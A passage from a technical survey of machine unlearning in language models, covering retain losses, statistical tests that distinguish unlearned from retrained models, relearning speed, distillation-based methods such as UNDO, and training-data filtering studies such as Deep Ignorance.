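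Yao and colleagues had already found in 2023 that cross-entropy on normal data preserved ordinary behaviour poorly and that KL divergence from the original model worked best. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) calls this KL term the standard choice and puts the original model's distribution first, as above. In that order, the loss mainly penalises the model for giving a low probability to tokens the original model made likely, and it penalises new quirks only slightly. If a meaningless token's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the divergence is only about 0.001. It is about 0.006 with the distributions swapped, as in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026).

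JensUn++ uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence both for its retain loss and for its refusals. *Unlearning That Lasts* proves that this divergence has smaller gradients than the KL divergence. JensUn++ also puts half the weight on the first token of each answer, because a different first token can change the whole reply.

RMU's retain loss instead penalises the squared distance between the model's activations and the original's at one layer. If these activations match exactly and the later layers haven't changed, the outputs are identical too. In practice the match is approximate, and the loss depends only on the size of an error, not its direction. A small error that changes the next token might therefore be penalised less than a larger one that doesn't affect the output.

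A developer can also alter the forgetting update itself. When the weights change by a small amount $\Delta\theta$, the retain loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_r \approx \nabla \mathcal{L}_r \cdot \Delta\theta,$$

which is zero if the update is perpendicular to the gradient of the retain loss. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, compute the gradients for a small batch of retained examples and subtract from the forgetting update everything that lies in the directions they span. For a model with two weights, if the forgetting update is (3, 4) and the retain gradient points along the first weight, only (0, 4) remains. (They measure angles after rescaling the weights as the optimiser does.) Across three benchmarks, adding this step to SimNPO improved forgetting by up to 62% and retention by up to 31%, on a measure of how easily text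 can be extracted from the model.

The guarantee holds only to first order, so it weakens as the steps get larger. A small batch also spans few directions in a model with billions of weights, so an update that is harmless to those examples may harm others. Even on the batch, keeping the cross-entropy constant would hold "eggs" at 40% but allow "cups" and "spoons" to swap probabilities.

### How small the shift must be

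Suppose an observer knows the probabilities that both the reference model and the unlearned model give to every token. She collects $n$ tokens from one of them and adds up $\log(\pi_R / \pi_U)$, the log of the ratio between the two probabilities. No other test gives fewer misses for the same rate of false alarms. If the text came from the reference model, the sum grows on average by

$$D = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_R \,\|\, \pi_U)$$

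per token, and reaches about $nD$. To avoid false alarms, she has to accept texts with sums near $nD$ as coming from the reference model. The unlearned model is about $e^{-nD}$ times as likely as the reference model to produce any such text. The reference model's probabilities for all these texts add up to at most 1, so the chance that the unlearned model produces one of them, and escapes detection, is roughly

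$$\Pr[\text{miss}] \approx e^{-nD}.$$

Setting this to 1% gives $n = \ln(100)/D \approx 4.6/D$. For $D = 0.001$ nats, the observer needs about 4,600 tokens, or roughly 3,500 English words. A divergence that small is hard to see in a single prediction. For example, it is the divergence between a 50–50 choice of two tokens and a choice of about 52–48.

The formula gives the long-run rate and omits a correction that matters at this length. If the observer also wants false alarms below 5%, a normal approximation gives about 7,900 tokens, or about 10,800 if she wants both errors at 1%. If she instead checks the sum as she goes and stops once the evidence is strong enough, she needs about 4,500 tokens on average for 1% errors of both kinds. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses this kind of sequential test to estimate how much text it takes to tell a better language model from a worse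 one.

The calculation also treats tokens as independent draws with the same divergence. In real text, each token depends on those before it, and a shift may occur mostly in a few kinds of prompt, so the number of tokens needed to detect it can vary widely. An observer normally wouldn't know both distributions and would have to estimate them from samples, which takes more text. Two reference models trained with different seeds probably differ by more than 0.001 nats per token, so the observer needs to find a shift common to unlearned models but absent from reference models.

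If unlearning does cause a shared shift, however, the developer must keep it very small. To keep an observer who starts at 50–50 from being right more than 55% of the time, $nD$ must stay below about 0.03. If the observer collects a million tokens, that limits the divergence to about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ per token.

An observer can also choose prompts on which small changes to the model have large effects. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) looks for prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place, then lowers the temperature. The logits are divided by the temperature before the softmax, so lowering it enlarges the differences between them. Suppose two logits are tied and unlearning raises one by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability goes from 50% to 50.25%, which would take hundreds of thousands of samples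 to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it goes from 50% to 99.995%.

These prompts are easy to find. Chauvin and colleagues send random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one first token. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial services they tested. Repeating the prompts later shows whether the model has changed, at about a thirtieth of the cost of the next cheapest method that uses only text. If a service reveals token probabilities, an observer can compare them directly, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) does, though they can vary slightly between identical requests to the same service.

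Both methods compare a model with its own earlier replies, so they would also react to routine fine-tuning or full retraining, and they can't show that a change was due to unlearning. But a developer still can't rely on a small average divergence over ordinary prompts, because an observer using these methods may choose other prompts.

### Choosing what to protect

Every retain loss covers only a sample of what the model should keep, so the choice of sample matters. Yao and colleagues found that the sample's format matters too. If the forget set contains questions and answers and the retain set contains book text, the model can learn to behave differently whenever it sees a question.

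Peleg and colleagues built SUITE (Selective Unlearning of Isolated Topics and Events) to test this boundary in detail. It covers four topics, with 25 facts to remove from each. For the Challenger disaster, one of these facts is that the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. The retained questions fall into several groups:

- **Related topics**, in 16 tiers of decreasing closeness. Tier 0 covers the shuttle Challenger apart from the disaster, such as the year of its first flight. Later tiers move on to the shuttle Columbia, other space missions and other accidents. The five most distant tiers appear only in the test.
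- **The same form**, such as "How many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish the 100m?"
- **The same words**, such as the depth of Challenger Deep in the ocean or the maker of the Challenger muscle car.
- **General knowledge**, such as the year of Julius Caesar's assassination.

A narrower training set, modelled on an earlier benchmark, served as a comparison. Its questions about the disaster are all direct, and its retained questions come only from tiers 1 to 5. On the narrow benchmark's own test, the models trained with each method seemed to forget most of the facts about the disaster and keep most of the rest. The same models did much worse on SUITE's test. The original model answered 44% of the tier 0 questions correctly, but four of the six methods reduced this to zero, including JensUn++, whose model refused to say when Challenger first flew.

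The word "Challenger" alone disrupted some models. The model trained with RMU on the narrow set produced gibberish on all ten test questions that contained the word, including one asking which of its letters is the first to appear twice. When Peleg and colleagues wrote "challenger" in lower case, the model's replies were readable again, but often wrong. An observer could discover the problem by asking about the car called the Challenger.

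They then trained the methods on SUITE's broader data. The table shows how many facts could still be extracted with at least one version of a question, and the accuracy on all retained questions. GradDiff is gradient ascent with a cross-entropy retain loss, and PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem.

| | Facts revealed, narrow data | Facts revealed, SUITE data | Retained accuracy, narrow data | Retained accuracy, SUITE data |
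|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 100% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| GradDiff | 16% | 4% | 23.8% | 45.2% |
| NPO | 96% | 12% | 40.8% | 39.8% |
| PDU | 92% | 36% | 39.5% | 46.8% |
| RMU | 100% | 100% | 46.9% | 49.8% |
| JensUn | 12% | 0% | 45.7% | 49.1% |
| JensUn++ | 4% | 0% | 47.1% | 50.5% |

Training on the broader data nearly doubled GradDiff's retained accuracy, to about the level that JensUn reached on the narrow data. It made NPO forget far more but didn't improve its retention, and RMU failed to remove the facts. Peleg and colleagues tuned the methods separately on the two training sets, so the data may not explain the whole difference. Which part of the broader data matters most is also unclear. When they left out the same-form, same-word or general-knowledge questions one at a time, JensUn++ lost at most two points of retained accuracy, with the largest loss for the same-form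 questions.

A model's accuracy can stay about the same while its behaviour changes. After NPO had removed all four topics one after another, the Llama model scored 58.2% on the MMLU exam, compared with 58.0% originally. But its replies to ordinary open-ended requests had become more repetitive, with their diversity score falling from 752 to 600, and another language model judging the replies tended to prefer the original's. JensUn++ came much closer to the original on both measures.

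### Forgetting what the model never knew

A person who asks a company to remove their data can't see which details its model learned, so they may list some it never learned. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Confess What You Know* that trying to unlearn those details too damages the model's other knowledge.

In one experiment, a model was taught some facts about 20 of TOFU's invented authors, while other facts about them were withheld. Gradient ascent was then applied to a forget set. In one run, this set contained only facts that the model had been taught. In the other, it contained the same facts plus an equal number that the model had never seen. After 60 steps, the average probability of the taught facts had fallen from 0.995 to about 0.3 in both runs. For facts about other authors, which the model was supposed to keep, it fell from 0.995 to 0.66 in the first run and 0.41 in the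 second. Adding the unseen facts therefore did much more damage to knowledge the model was supposed to keep, with almost no additional forgetting of the taught facts.

Kim and colleagues explain this using the same first-order approximation as Zhou and colleagues. The gradient for a memorised fact overlapped little with the gradient for retained knowledge, so unlearning that fact did limited harm. The gradient for an unknown fact overlapped much more. With nothing specific to erase, the update mostly disturbs whatever the model uses to answer questions of that kind. The size of the update probably also contributes, because gradient ascent makes its largest updates on answers to which the model already assigns low probability, and NPO starts with the same updates.

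The problem is worst when a developer has to write a forget set without the training data. Kim and colleagues compared three ways of doing this on TOFU. When a language model wrote questions and answers about the authors in the dataset from memory, 91% of them concerned things that the target model had never learned, and unlearning them raised the loss on retained data by 3.53. A method from an earlier benchmark reduced these figures to 68% and 0.31. Their own method prompts the target model about a person, follows up on the answers and keeps only claims that the model repeats consistently. This reduced the figures to 54% and 0.11.

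If the model never learned a fact, retraining without it would change nothing. The original model already answers as the reference model would, so unlearning should leave it unchanged.

### When preserving the original is a mistake

The retain losses above and SUITE's scores use the original model as the standard. Yao and colleagues say they do this because retraining costs too much, and they assume unlearning should not affect outputs on normal prompts. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) requires an unlearned model to keep the original's loss on retained and unseen data, but defines exact unlearning as matching the distribution of retrained models. A method can meet both requirements only if training on the forget set did not improve the original model's predictions on retained and unseen data.

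Suppose the Marroz biography also describes a small literary magazine, which a retained article mentions in passing. When asked what year the magazine was founded, the original model answers correctly 70% of the time and the reference model 30%. If the retain set includes this question, a KL loss will hold the unlearned model at 70%, which preserves something the model learned from the biography. Counting answers only as right or wrong, the unlearned model's divergence from the reference is 0.34 nats per answer, and by the formula above about 14 answers are enough to detect this difference.

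The opposite mistake is to remove knowledge that the retained data still support. *DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this, built from five documents about invented professors. Each document describes the same 60 professors in a different style, plus 12 who appear nowhere else. A model that unlearns one document should lose that document's wording and its 12 unique professors but still know the 60 shared ones, as a model retrained without the document would. Most of the nine methods tested could remove the wording, but they often failed to remove the unique facts without damaging the shared ones.

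Some loss of other knowledge may be unavoidable. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, proves under certain assumptions that a model cannot forget something learned in the main training run without losing some other knowledge, at least if it stays close to the original model. Facts added by fine-tuning can be removed without such a loss by going back to the earlier model, so benchmarks built on them can make retention look easier than it is. But a reference model may also lack some of the knowledge lost in unlearning, in which case unlearning should not aim for zero loss.

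*RippleBench* (2025) measures side effects by plotting the change in a model's knowledge against distance in meaning from the removed concept. Researchers generally want the curve to be high near the concept and close to zero far away. For indistinguishability, the curve should match the one obtained by comparing the reference model with the original, whatever its shape.

The original model is still a good target on prompts that the forget set never influenced. Its answers there are as typical of training without the biography as those of a reference model with a different seed, although an observer who has the original could notice how closely the unlearned model follows it. Nearby topics such as the magazine are harder. Leaving them out of the retain set stops the retain loss from preserving the knowledge, but doesn't provide other answers as targets. On a benchmark where retraining takes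 little compute, a developer can train several reference models and find the retained questions on which they differ from original models by more than a change of seed would explain. For those questions, the reference models' answers should be the targets.

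## Why matching behaviour does not match the weights

A developer could make a model match the reference model's outputs on every question, about Delfina Marroz or anything else, and an observer with the weights could still tell the two apart by measuring how fast the facts returned in further training. Lee, Foote and colleagues found that their matched models relearned removed skills unusually fast, and traced the difference to the weights those models started from.

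### Two copies of one reference model

Lee and colleagues' original model knew English and Korean, and their reference model knew only English. They trained two models to match the reference model, one starting from the original model's weights and the other from random weights. Both ended up with almost the same outputs as the reference model.

They then trained all three on about 8 million tokens of Korean and measured the error on other Korean text as they went. The copy that began as the original model picked up Korean quickly. The copy that began with random weights was about as slow as the reference model. The same happened with 300-million-parameter models that had to relearn multiplication and division, and the pattern held at each of the ten learning rates they tried. (Their paper uses the names differently: it calls the original model the "reference model" and the reference model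 the "oracle".)

The two copies had the same training target and nearly the same outputs, so the difference in speed must come from the weights they started with. A model with only two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose the log-odds of "Lisbon" as Marroz's birthplace are

$$z = -1.39 + ab.$$

The constant represents the guess from her name and gives the reference probability of 20%. The weight $b$ sets how strongly the model recognises her as the novelist in the biography, and $a$ connects that recognition to "Lisbon". After training on the biography, $a = 1.2$ and $b = 3$, so $z$ is 2.21 and the probability is 90%.

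The developer now trains the model to output 20%. Each small step changes $a$ in proportion to $b$, and $b$ in proportion to $a$, which keeps $b^2 - a^2$ constant at 7.56. Training stops when $ab = 0$, leaving $a$ at 0 and $b$ at about 2.75. The connection to "Lisbon" is gone, but the recognition is nearly intact. A reference model might have $a = 0$ and $b = 0.1$ yet give exactly the same answer.

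If someone then trains both models on "Lisbon" with a step size of 0.1, the first step raises $z$ by $0.1 \times 0.8 \times b^2$, where 0.8 is the gap between the current probability and 1. The probability of "Lisbon" rises from 20% to 31% in the matched model and to 20.01% in the reference model.

Real networks spread knowledge across many weights. In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a personal account of the work, the paper's lead author argues that these weights support many behaviours at once, so fine-tuning for different outputs leaves most of the underlying structure in place. Later training then only has to reconnect it. He says he has no formal argument that this must happen, but the experiments fit his explanation.

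### Distilling into a fresh network

The copy that began with random weights had the right outputs and roughly the right relearning speed, but making it required a reference model. Lee and colleagues therefore tried using an ordinary unlearned model instead. The developer first unlearns the content with a method that takes little compute, then trains a new network, the student, to match the outputs of the unlearned model, the teacher, on the original training text. Training one model on another's outputs is called *distillation*. In the two-weight example, the student's $b$ starts near zero, and training does not push it to grow because the teacher's answers no longer depend on $b$.

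The students relearned more slowly than their teachers with all three unlearning methods tested: GradDiff (gradient ascent with a retain loss), RMU, and MaxEnt, which pushes the model's predictions on the forget set towards giving every token the same probability. In some cases, the students relearned almost as slowly as the reference model.

The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic, where the unlearning had worked poorly. The RMU teacher solved only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems and still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher. If a teacher's probabilities still contain the knowledge, the student can learn it from them.

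This can happen even if the student never reads the forget set. Suppose one retained article says that Marroz spent a year in Porto. After "Marroz lived in", a teacher that still knows the biography gives a high probability to "Lisbon" as well as "Porto", and the student learns to do the same. In an online discussion of their paper, Lee and colleagues describe a preliminary experiment with simple stories in which they removed the forget set from the distillation text but did not unlearn the teacher. The student still did well on the removed material. The same shortcut worked for English and Korean, where the forget set and the retained text have little in common.

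Unlearning before distilling requires fewer labels than filtering the whole corpus, because the developer labels only the examples used in unlearning. In the language experiment, these were less than 0.01% of the training data. The disadvantage is the amount of computation, since each student in these experiments trained for as many steps as the model it replaced. Lee and colleagues were surprised that distillation took so long, and suggest that their original models may have had unusually short training runs.

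### Starting from a damaged copy

To reduce the computation, they developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which starts the student from a damaged copy of the teacher:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

Here $N$ is a set of random weights like those used to start a new network. The mixing coefficient $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the teacher's weights to discard, and $\beta$ sets the size of the noise that replaces them. With $\alpha = 0$ the student has the teacher's weights, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it is a newly initialized network. With $\beta = 0$ the weights only shrink. For example, if $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.5 with a random draw of 0.2 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212.

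The student then trains on the teacher's outputs until it reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on retained material or has gone through the training text once. More damage takes longer to repair but makes relearning slower. For Korean, resistance to relearning increased roughly in proportion to the computation, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ made a noticeable difference. For arithmetic, $\alpha$ had to reach about 0.55 before it helped much. The choice of $\beta$ mattered far less.

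Lee and colleagues report that a model treated with UNDO at its strongest setting resisted relearning as well as a retrained model, and that the treatment took 60–80% of the computation of retraining. Getting halfway from the plain unlearned model's resistance to the retrained model's took about 30%. A commenter in the online discussion, who had hoped for strong results at around 1%, found this underwhelming and suggested concentrating the noise on the weights that matter most. Lee and colleagues agreed that this was promising. Their lead author has since become more pessimistic about efficient methods, and suspects that none can robustly remove a capability after training. He thinks that robust removal requires enough damage to the weights, but that such damage is not sufficient.

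UNDO was less successful on the hazardous knowledge in WMDP. Lee and colleagues used the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, which Google had trained on 2 trillion tokens. They did not have Google's training text and could distil on only 300 million tokens, 0.015% as many. The table shows how well the students recovered their general knowledge, measured by MMLU.

| α (with β = 0) | MMLU accuracy after distillation |
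|---|---|
| Original model | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. Lee and colleagues therefore used $\alpha = 0.25$. At that setting, hazardous knowledge consistently returned more slowly than after unlearning alone, but other methods offered a similar trade-off between resistance and general ability. They attribute this to the short distillation. In their small models, distillation at $\alpha = 0.6$ had needed about 35% of the original amount of training text for Korean and 20% for arithmetic. A company with its own training data could probably do better, but they couldn't test this. They also had no Gemma model trained without the hazardous text, so the experiment can't show whether the students relearned at the same speed as such a model.

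### Odd outputs survive distillation

Distillation copies whatever the teacher's outputs contain, including signs of unlearning. In the language experiment, the MaxEnt teacher's average loss on Korean text rose from 3.47 to 12.38 nats per token. A uniform guess over the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary would give about 12.45, so the teacher's predictions were almost uniform. With GradDiff the loss reached 35, far worse than random guessing. The distillation text was half Korean, so the students were trained to reproduce this behaviour.

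A model trained only on English would probably not behave like that. Partway through a page of Korean, it could at least assign the characters already on the page a higher probability than a random English word. An observer who can see token probabilities might therefore recognise the student as easily as the teacher. The table compares the models in the language experiment.

| Model | Outputs on Korean | Speed of relearning |
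|---|---|---|
| Original model after MaxEnt | Almost uniform | Much faster than the reference |
| Original model trained to match the reference | Match the reference | Much faster than the reference |
| Fresh network trained to match the MaxEnt model | Trained to be almost uniform | Much closer to the reference |
| Fresh network trained to match the reference | Match the reference | About the same as the reference |

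Only the last model passes both tests, and making it required the reference model. A developer without a reference model could try a teacher with more natural outputs, such as one that guesses and refuses on questions about Marroz in the same proportions as on questions about made-up Portuguese novelists. Nobody appears to have tested whether a student of such a teacher would pass as a model that never trained on the content.

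The developer could also unlearn the teacher and then leave the forget set out of the distillation text, so that the student is never trained on the strange outputs. The same commenter argued that a model unlearned with RMU produces noise on harmful text and behaves almost normally elsewhere, so distilling from it is much like using it as a classifier to filter the data. Lee and colleagues replied that small differences on harmless text probably matter too, but they had not tested this. If the commenter is right, training on the noise may add little, and leaving out the harmful passages would keep the student from copying it.

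UNDO may leave a further trace in the weights. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the student starts from a shrunken copy of the teacher, which was derived from the original model. Someone with the original model might therefore detect the relationship using tests like those of Zhu and colleagues, whereas a fresh student's weights are not derived from the original. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* also cites research in which a teacher passed on traits through seemingly unrelated text, but only to students that shared its initial weights. A partly damaged copy still shares some of those weights, so it could learn more from the teacher's outputs than they were meant to teach.

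### Relearning speed as a test of resemblance

Further training is a computation on the model's weights, so an (ε, δ) guarantee for the weights also covers the model that results from it. If unlearned models satisfy a tight guarantee, they must relearn the content at about the same speeds as reference models. A clear difference in speed is therefore evidence that an observer with the weights can tell the two kinds of model apart.

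The test has to distinguish remembering from learning for the first time. Any model would learn the facts if trained on all twenty pages of the Marroz biography. In Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, even the reference model reached about 50% accuracy on the removed operations. A better test is to train each model on ten of the pages and question it about the other ten. The reference model can only infer or guess those facts, so an unlearned model that does much better must have kept some of what it had learned.

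Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, ran a test of this kind on image classifiers. In one experiment, the forget set was 500 unusual photographs of airplanes. After unlearning, the classifiers recognised about 50% of them, the same as a classifier retrained without them. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained all of these classifiers further on only the retained images. With many unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten airplanes rose to nearly 100%, while the retrained classifier stayed at 50%.

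When the forget set contained typical images instead, unlearned and retrained classifiers behaved similarly. Typical images have low memorization scores, so there is little to remove or recover.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, made the same comparison for language models on TOFU. They measured *extraction strength*, one minus the smallest fraction of an answer that the model must be given before it completes the rest word for word. If the model needs the first nine of ten tokens, the score is 0.1. The table gives averages over three sizes of forget set for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The last column combines nine scores on retained material, measured before the further training. FRP, their own method, sets a small fraction of the weights to zero.

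| | Before further training | After training on retained data | After training on retained and forget data | General performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| RMU | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| FRP, strongest forgetting | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Before further training, the RMU model was very close to the reference model on both measures. After one pass of training on the retained and forget data, its extraction strength was about nine times the reference model's. FRP stayed much closer to the reference model but lost about a quarter of its general performance, which an observer could notice without further training.

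### Relearning too slowly

Researchers usually treat slow relearning as a success. Siddiqui and colleagues consider a method ideal if the unlearned model's accuracy after relearning is no higher than a retrained model's, however low it is. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) makes the relearning delay the quantity to maximise. A long delay may help prevent recovery, but a model that relearns much more slowly than the reference can also be distinguished from it. If reference models with different seeds take 90 to 110 steps to learn that Marroz was born in Lisbon, a model that takes 300 is as easy to tell apart from them as one that takes 30.

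Both kinds of error occur in practice. In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) tested image generators that had unlearned a class of images. On MNIST (handwritten digits), the unlearned model regained the class more slowly than a model retrained without it, but on CelebA (celebrity photographs), it regained the class faster. They take the slower relearning as a sign that the data had gone and the faster relearning as a sign that the model still contained it. Under the strict definition, both differences are traces.

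An unlearned model can also relearn the content too slowly at first and too fast later. In the simplified example earlier, thirty steps of gradient ascent lowered the probability of "1931" to about one in 50 million. Raising it back to the reference value of 2% at the same rate takes about fourteen steps. If the model's recognition of Marroz is still intact, it may then overtake the reference model. The two could have the same accuracy when they cross, so a fair test compares their whole learning curves.

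### Predicting recovery from the weights

Relearning tests take time, and some researchers have looked for a measurement that predicts the result. Siddiqui and colleagues found that unlearned classifiers resisted relearning better when their weights were further from the original model's. They also resisted better when error rose along the straight line between the two sets of weights. A model whose weights have changed a lot is less likely to have kept its old structure.

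But a model's weights can move far without the model forgetting the content. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues added random noise to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, moving its weights almost as far as FRP had. Its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 58% to 56%. Further training did not raise the score, but only because the model had never lost the knowledge.

Their measure, FRAG, considers which weights moved. For the weight $W_{ij}$, which connects input $j$ of a layer to output $i$, let $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ be the typical size of that input on forget and retained text. The weight's importance to each is

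$$\mathcal{F}_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r}, \qquad \mathcal{R}_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f},$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If $D$ holds the squared change in every weight, then

$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(\mathcal{F}, D) - \cos(\mathcal{R}, D).$$

The score is high when unlearning has mainly changed weights that matter for the forget set. This should predict recovery because the gradient for $W_{ij}$ is proportional to the input it multiplies. If an input is active on the biography but inactive on recipes, training on recipes can't restore the weights attached to it. The argument is weaker when further training includes pages of the biography, which activate those inputs again.

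Even under that harder test, FRAG had a rank correlation of −0.78 with recovery across 30 models, compared with −0.36 for distance. A value of −1 would mean that a higher score always went with less recovery. When Chen, Hsieh and colleagues left out the models made with FRP, the correlations were −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for distance. FRAG mostly separates methods that change selected weights from those that change nearly all of them. It is much less precise among the latter, which include most of the common methods.

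Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measure how sensitive the model's loss is to each weight instead. For a collection of texts $C$, the sensitivity of weight $i$ is the average squared gradient of the loss,

$$\hat{F}_i(C;\theta) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2,$$

and they report how far the whole list of sensitivities moves during unlearning, as a percentage of its original size. They do this for the forget set, for related text that the model should keep, and for general text. The table groups eleven methods that they applied to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to remove hazardous knowledge. The last column shows how much accuracy the model regained after a fixed amount of further training.

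| Methods | Shift on forget text | Shift on general text | Accuracy regained (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that hardly changed the model | Under 0.1% | Under 1% | Under 1 |
| RMU, adaptive RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 6–8% | 0.2–2% | 6–30 |
| Gradient ascent with and without a retain loss, and one other | 3–14% | 11–15% | 0–1 |

Larger internal shifts on forget text tended to go with more regained accuracy (rank correlation 0.65). A large shift therefore doesn't prove that the content was removed. RMU and adaptive RMU, for example, had shifts of 6–7% but regained 27 and 30 points. Low recovery doesn't prove removal either, because the first group had forgotten almost nothing and so had little to regain, and the last group had also lost their general abilities.

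TRIAGE can also detect changes that don't show up in accuracy. DPO (a preference-training method related to NPO) reduced accuracy on related questions by 6.6%, but TRIAGE measured a 17.8% shift on related text, more than twice the shift on the forget text. Ataee and Triantafillou can't tell whether the larger shift reflects hidden damage or a harmless internal change.

Every shift is measured from the original model, so the right amount of change is unknown. On TOFU, most methods barely changed the sensitivities, which could mean either that the methods failed or that removing a few invented authors requires very little change. A developer could measure the same shift in several of TOFU's reference models to see how much change an unlearned model should show.

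## Whether filtering the training data leaves fewer traces

A developer who deletes the Marroz biography before training, instead of removing its effects afterwards, ends up with the reference model itself. If $F$ is the set of documents that the filter removes, the finished model is a draw from

$$\mathcal{A}(D \setminus F).$$

Training on the filtered data produces the distribution that unlearning $F$ should reproduce, so ε and δ are both zero. The weights started as random numbers and never encoded the biography, so they can't contain a suppressed copy of it. No forgetting loss pushed any probability past its reference value, so an observer can't find a residue of unlearning.

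Filtering works only for content the developer knows about in advance. If somebody asks for the biography's removal a year after release, the developer has to filter the data and train the model again, which is the expense unlearning is meant to avoid.

The guarantee also covers only $F$, the documents that the filter removed. A developer who wants to remove a topic needs a model trained without any document that expresses it, but a real filter misses some of those documents and mistakenly removes some that don't express the topic. Some developers also replace words with placeholders, or repeat other documents to make up for the missing text. These errors and changes can leave traces that unlearning wouldn't.

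### What an observer could still notice

| Sign of filtering | What the observer needs | Would a model whose data never included the topic show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of a well-known topic | Text | Yes |
| Weakness in neighbouring subjects | Text or probabilities | Yes, but less if the filter removed harmless documents |
| A placeholder for removed words | The vocabulary or the weights | No |
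| A difference from an unfiltered sibling | Both models | Yes |

A missing field of knowledge is conspicuous, whereas nobody would be surprised that a model has never heard of Delfina Marroz. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine from the training data of small language models. When they asked one of the resulting chat models how to tell a cold from Covid, it answered that a cold is a lack of heat, usually below 10°C. Ordinary web text mentions colds so often that a reader could guess from this answer that someone had removed medicine. This isn't a trace under the strict definition, because a perfect reference model might give a similar answer, but it means that filtering can't keep the removal of a large topic private.

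The placeholder comes from one of Rathi and Radford's methods, which replaces every medical token with the same special token. An observer who can read the model's vocabulary would see an entry that ordinary models lack. Renaming the entry might not hide it, because the model has read this token constantly but never learned to produce it, which probably gives the token unusual weights. The model could also learn from the text around the placeholder. If a developer hid the facts in the Marroz biography this way, the model would still read "Delfina Marroz was born in" followed by the placeholder. It could learn that such a person exists and that text about her has gaps, which a model trained without the biography could not.

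Comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered sibling, one trained in the same way on the full data, makes the missing topic easy to find. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained such pairs of models with about 1 billion parameters. Filtering out medicine raised the loss on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, by 0.21 nats per token. It raised the loss on correct answers to medical questions by 1.27, while the loss on general text fell by 0.02, presumably because the filtered model had trained on more of it. Someone who had both models but didn't know what was missing could compare them on one subject after another until medicine stood out.

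*Diff Mining* (2026) automates the search for such differences by finding tokens whose logits differ between two models. One test compared a model with a fine-tuned copy that had been trained to play a guessing game without ever outputting the secret word, "smile". The tokens that stood out included "selfies", "photographers" and "emojis". Two models trained separately from scratch differ in many more ways, so the method may work less well for comparing a filtered model with its unfiltered counterpart.

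Developers have reasons to release both a filtered and an unfiltered model. Researchers need the unfiltered one as a baseline, and Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a fully capable one. A trusted user could then compare the two.

### Relearning after document filtering

Most of the evidence on filtered models comes from research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a two-stage filter on the training data could prevent such models from learning biology that might help someone build a weapon. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

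1. A large language model extracts technical terms from 15,231 papers that experts have labelled as close to the hazardous topic. After some pruning, this gives a list of 6,178 terms. Software flags every training document that contains at least two of them.
2. A smaller classifier reads the flagged documents and removes those that score above a threshold.

The strong filter skips the classifier and removes everything flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training run. The weak filter does the same in the main run but uses the classifier in a shorter final stage, where it removed 5.0% of the documents instead of 9.4%. Even with the classifier in both stages, filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

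The table gives the models' accuracy on WMDP's biology questions and on MMLU. Random guessing would score 25%. In the "options hidden" test, the model doesn't see the four options, and the one it gives the highest probability counts as its answer.

| | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| WMDP biology, guessable questions only | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
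| WMDP biology, guessable questions left out | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| WMDP biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

The guessable questions are the 405 that three other language models all answered correctly from the options alone. In many WMDP questions, the options contain clues to the answer. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%.

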